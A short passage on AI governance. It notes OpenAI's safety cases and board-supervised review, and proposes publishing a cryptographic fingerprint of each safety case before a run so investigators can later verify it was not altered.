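In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also said that its own safety advisory group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI could make this process easier for outsiders to check, without revealing confidential details, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the safety case before each run. This short code would no longer match if anyone changed the document, so after an incident investigators could confirm that they were reading the version written before the run.
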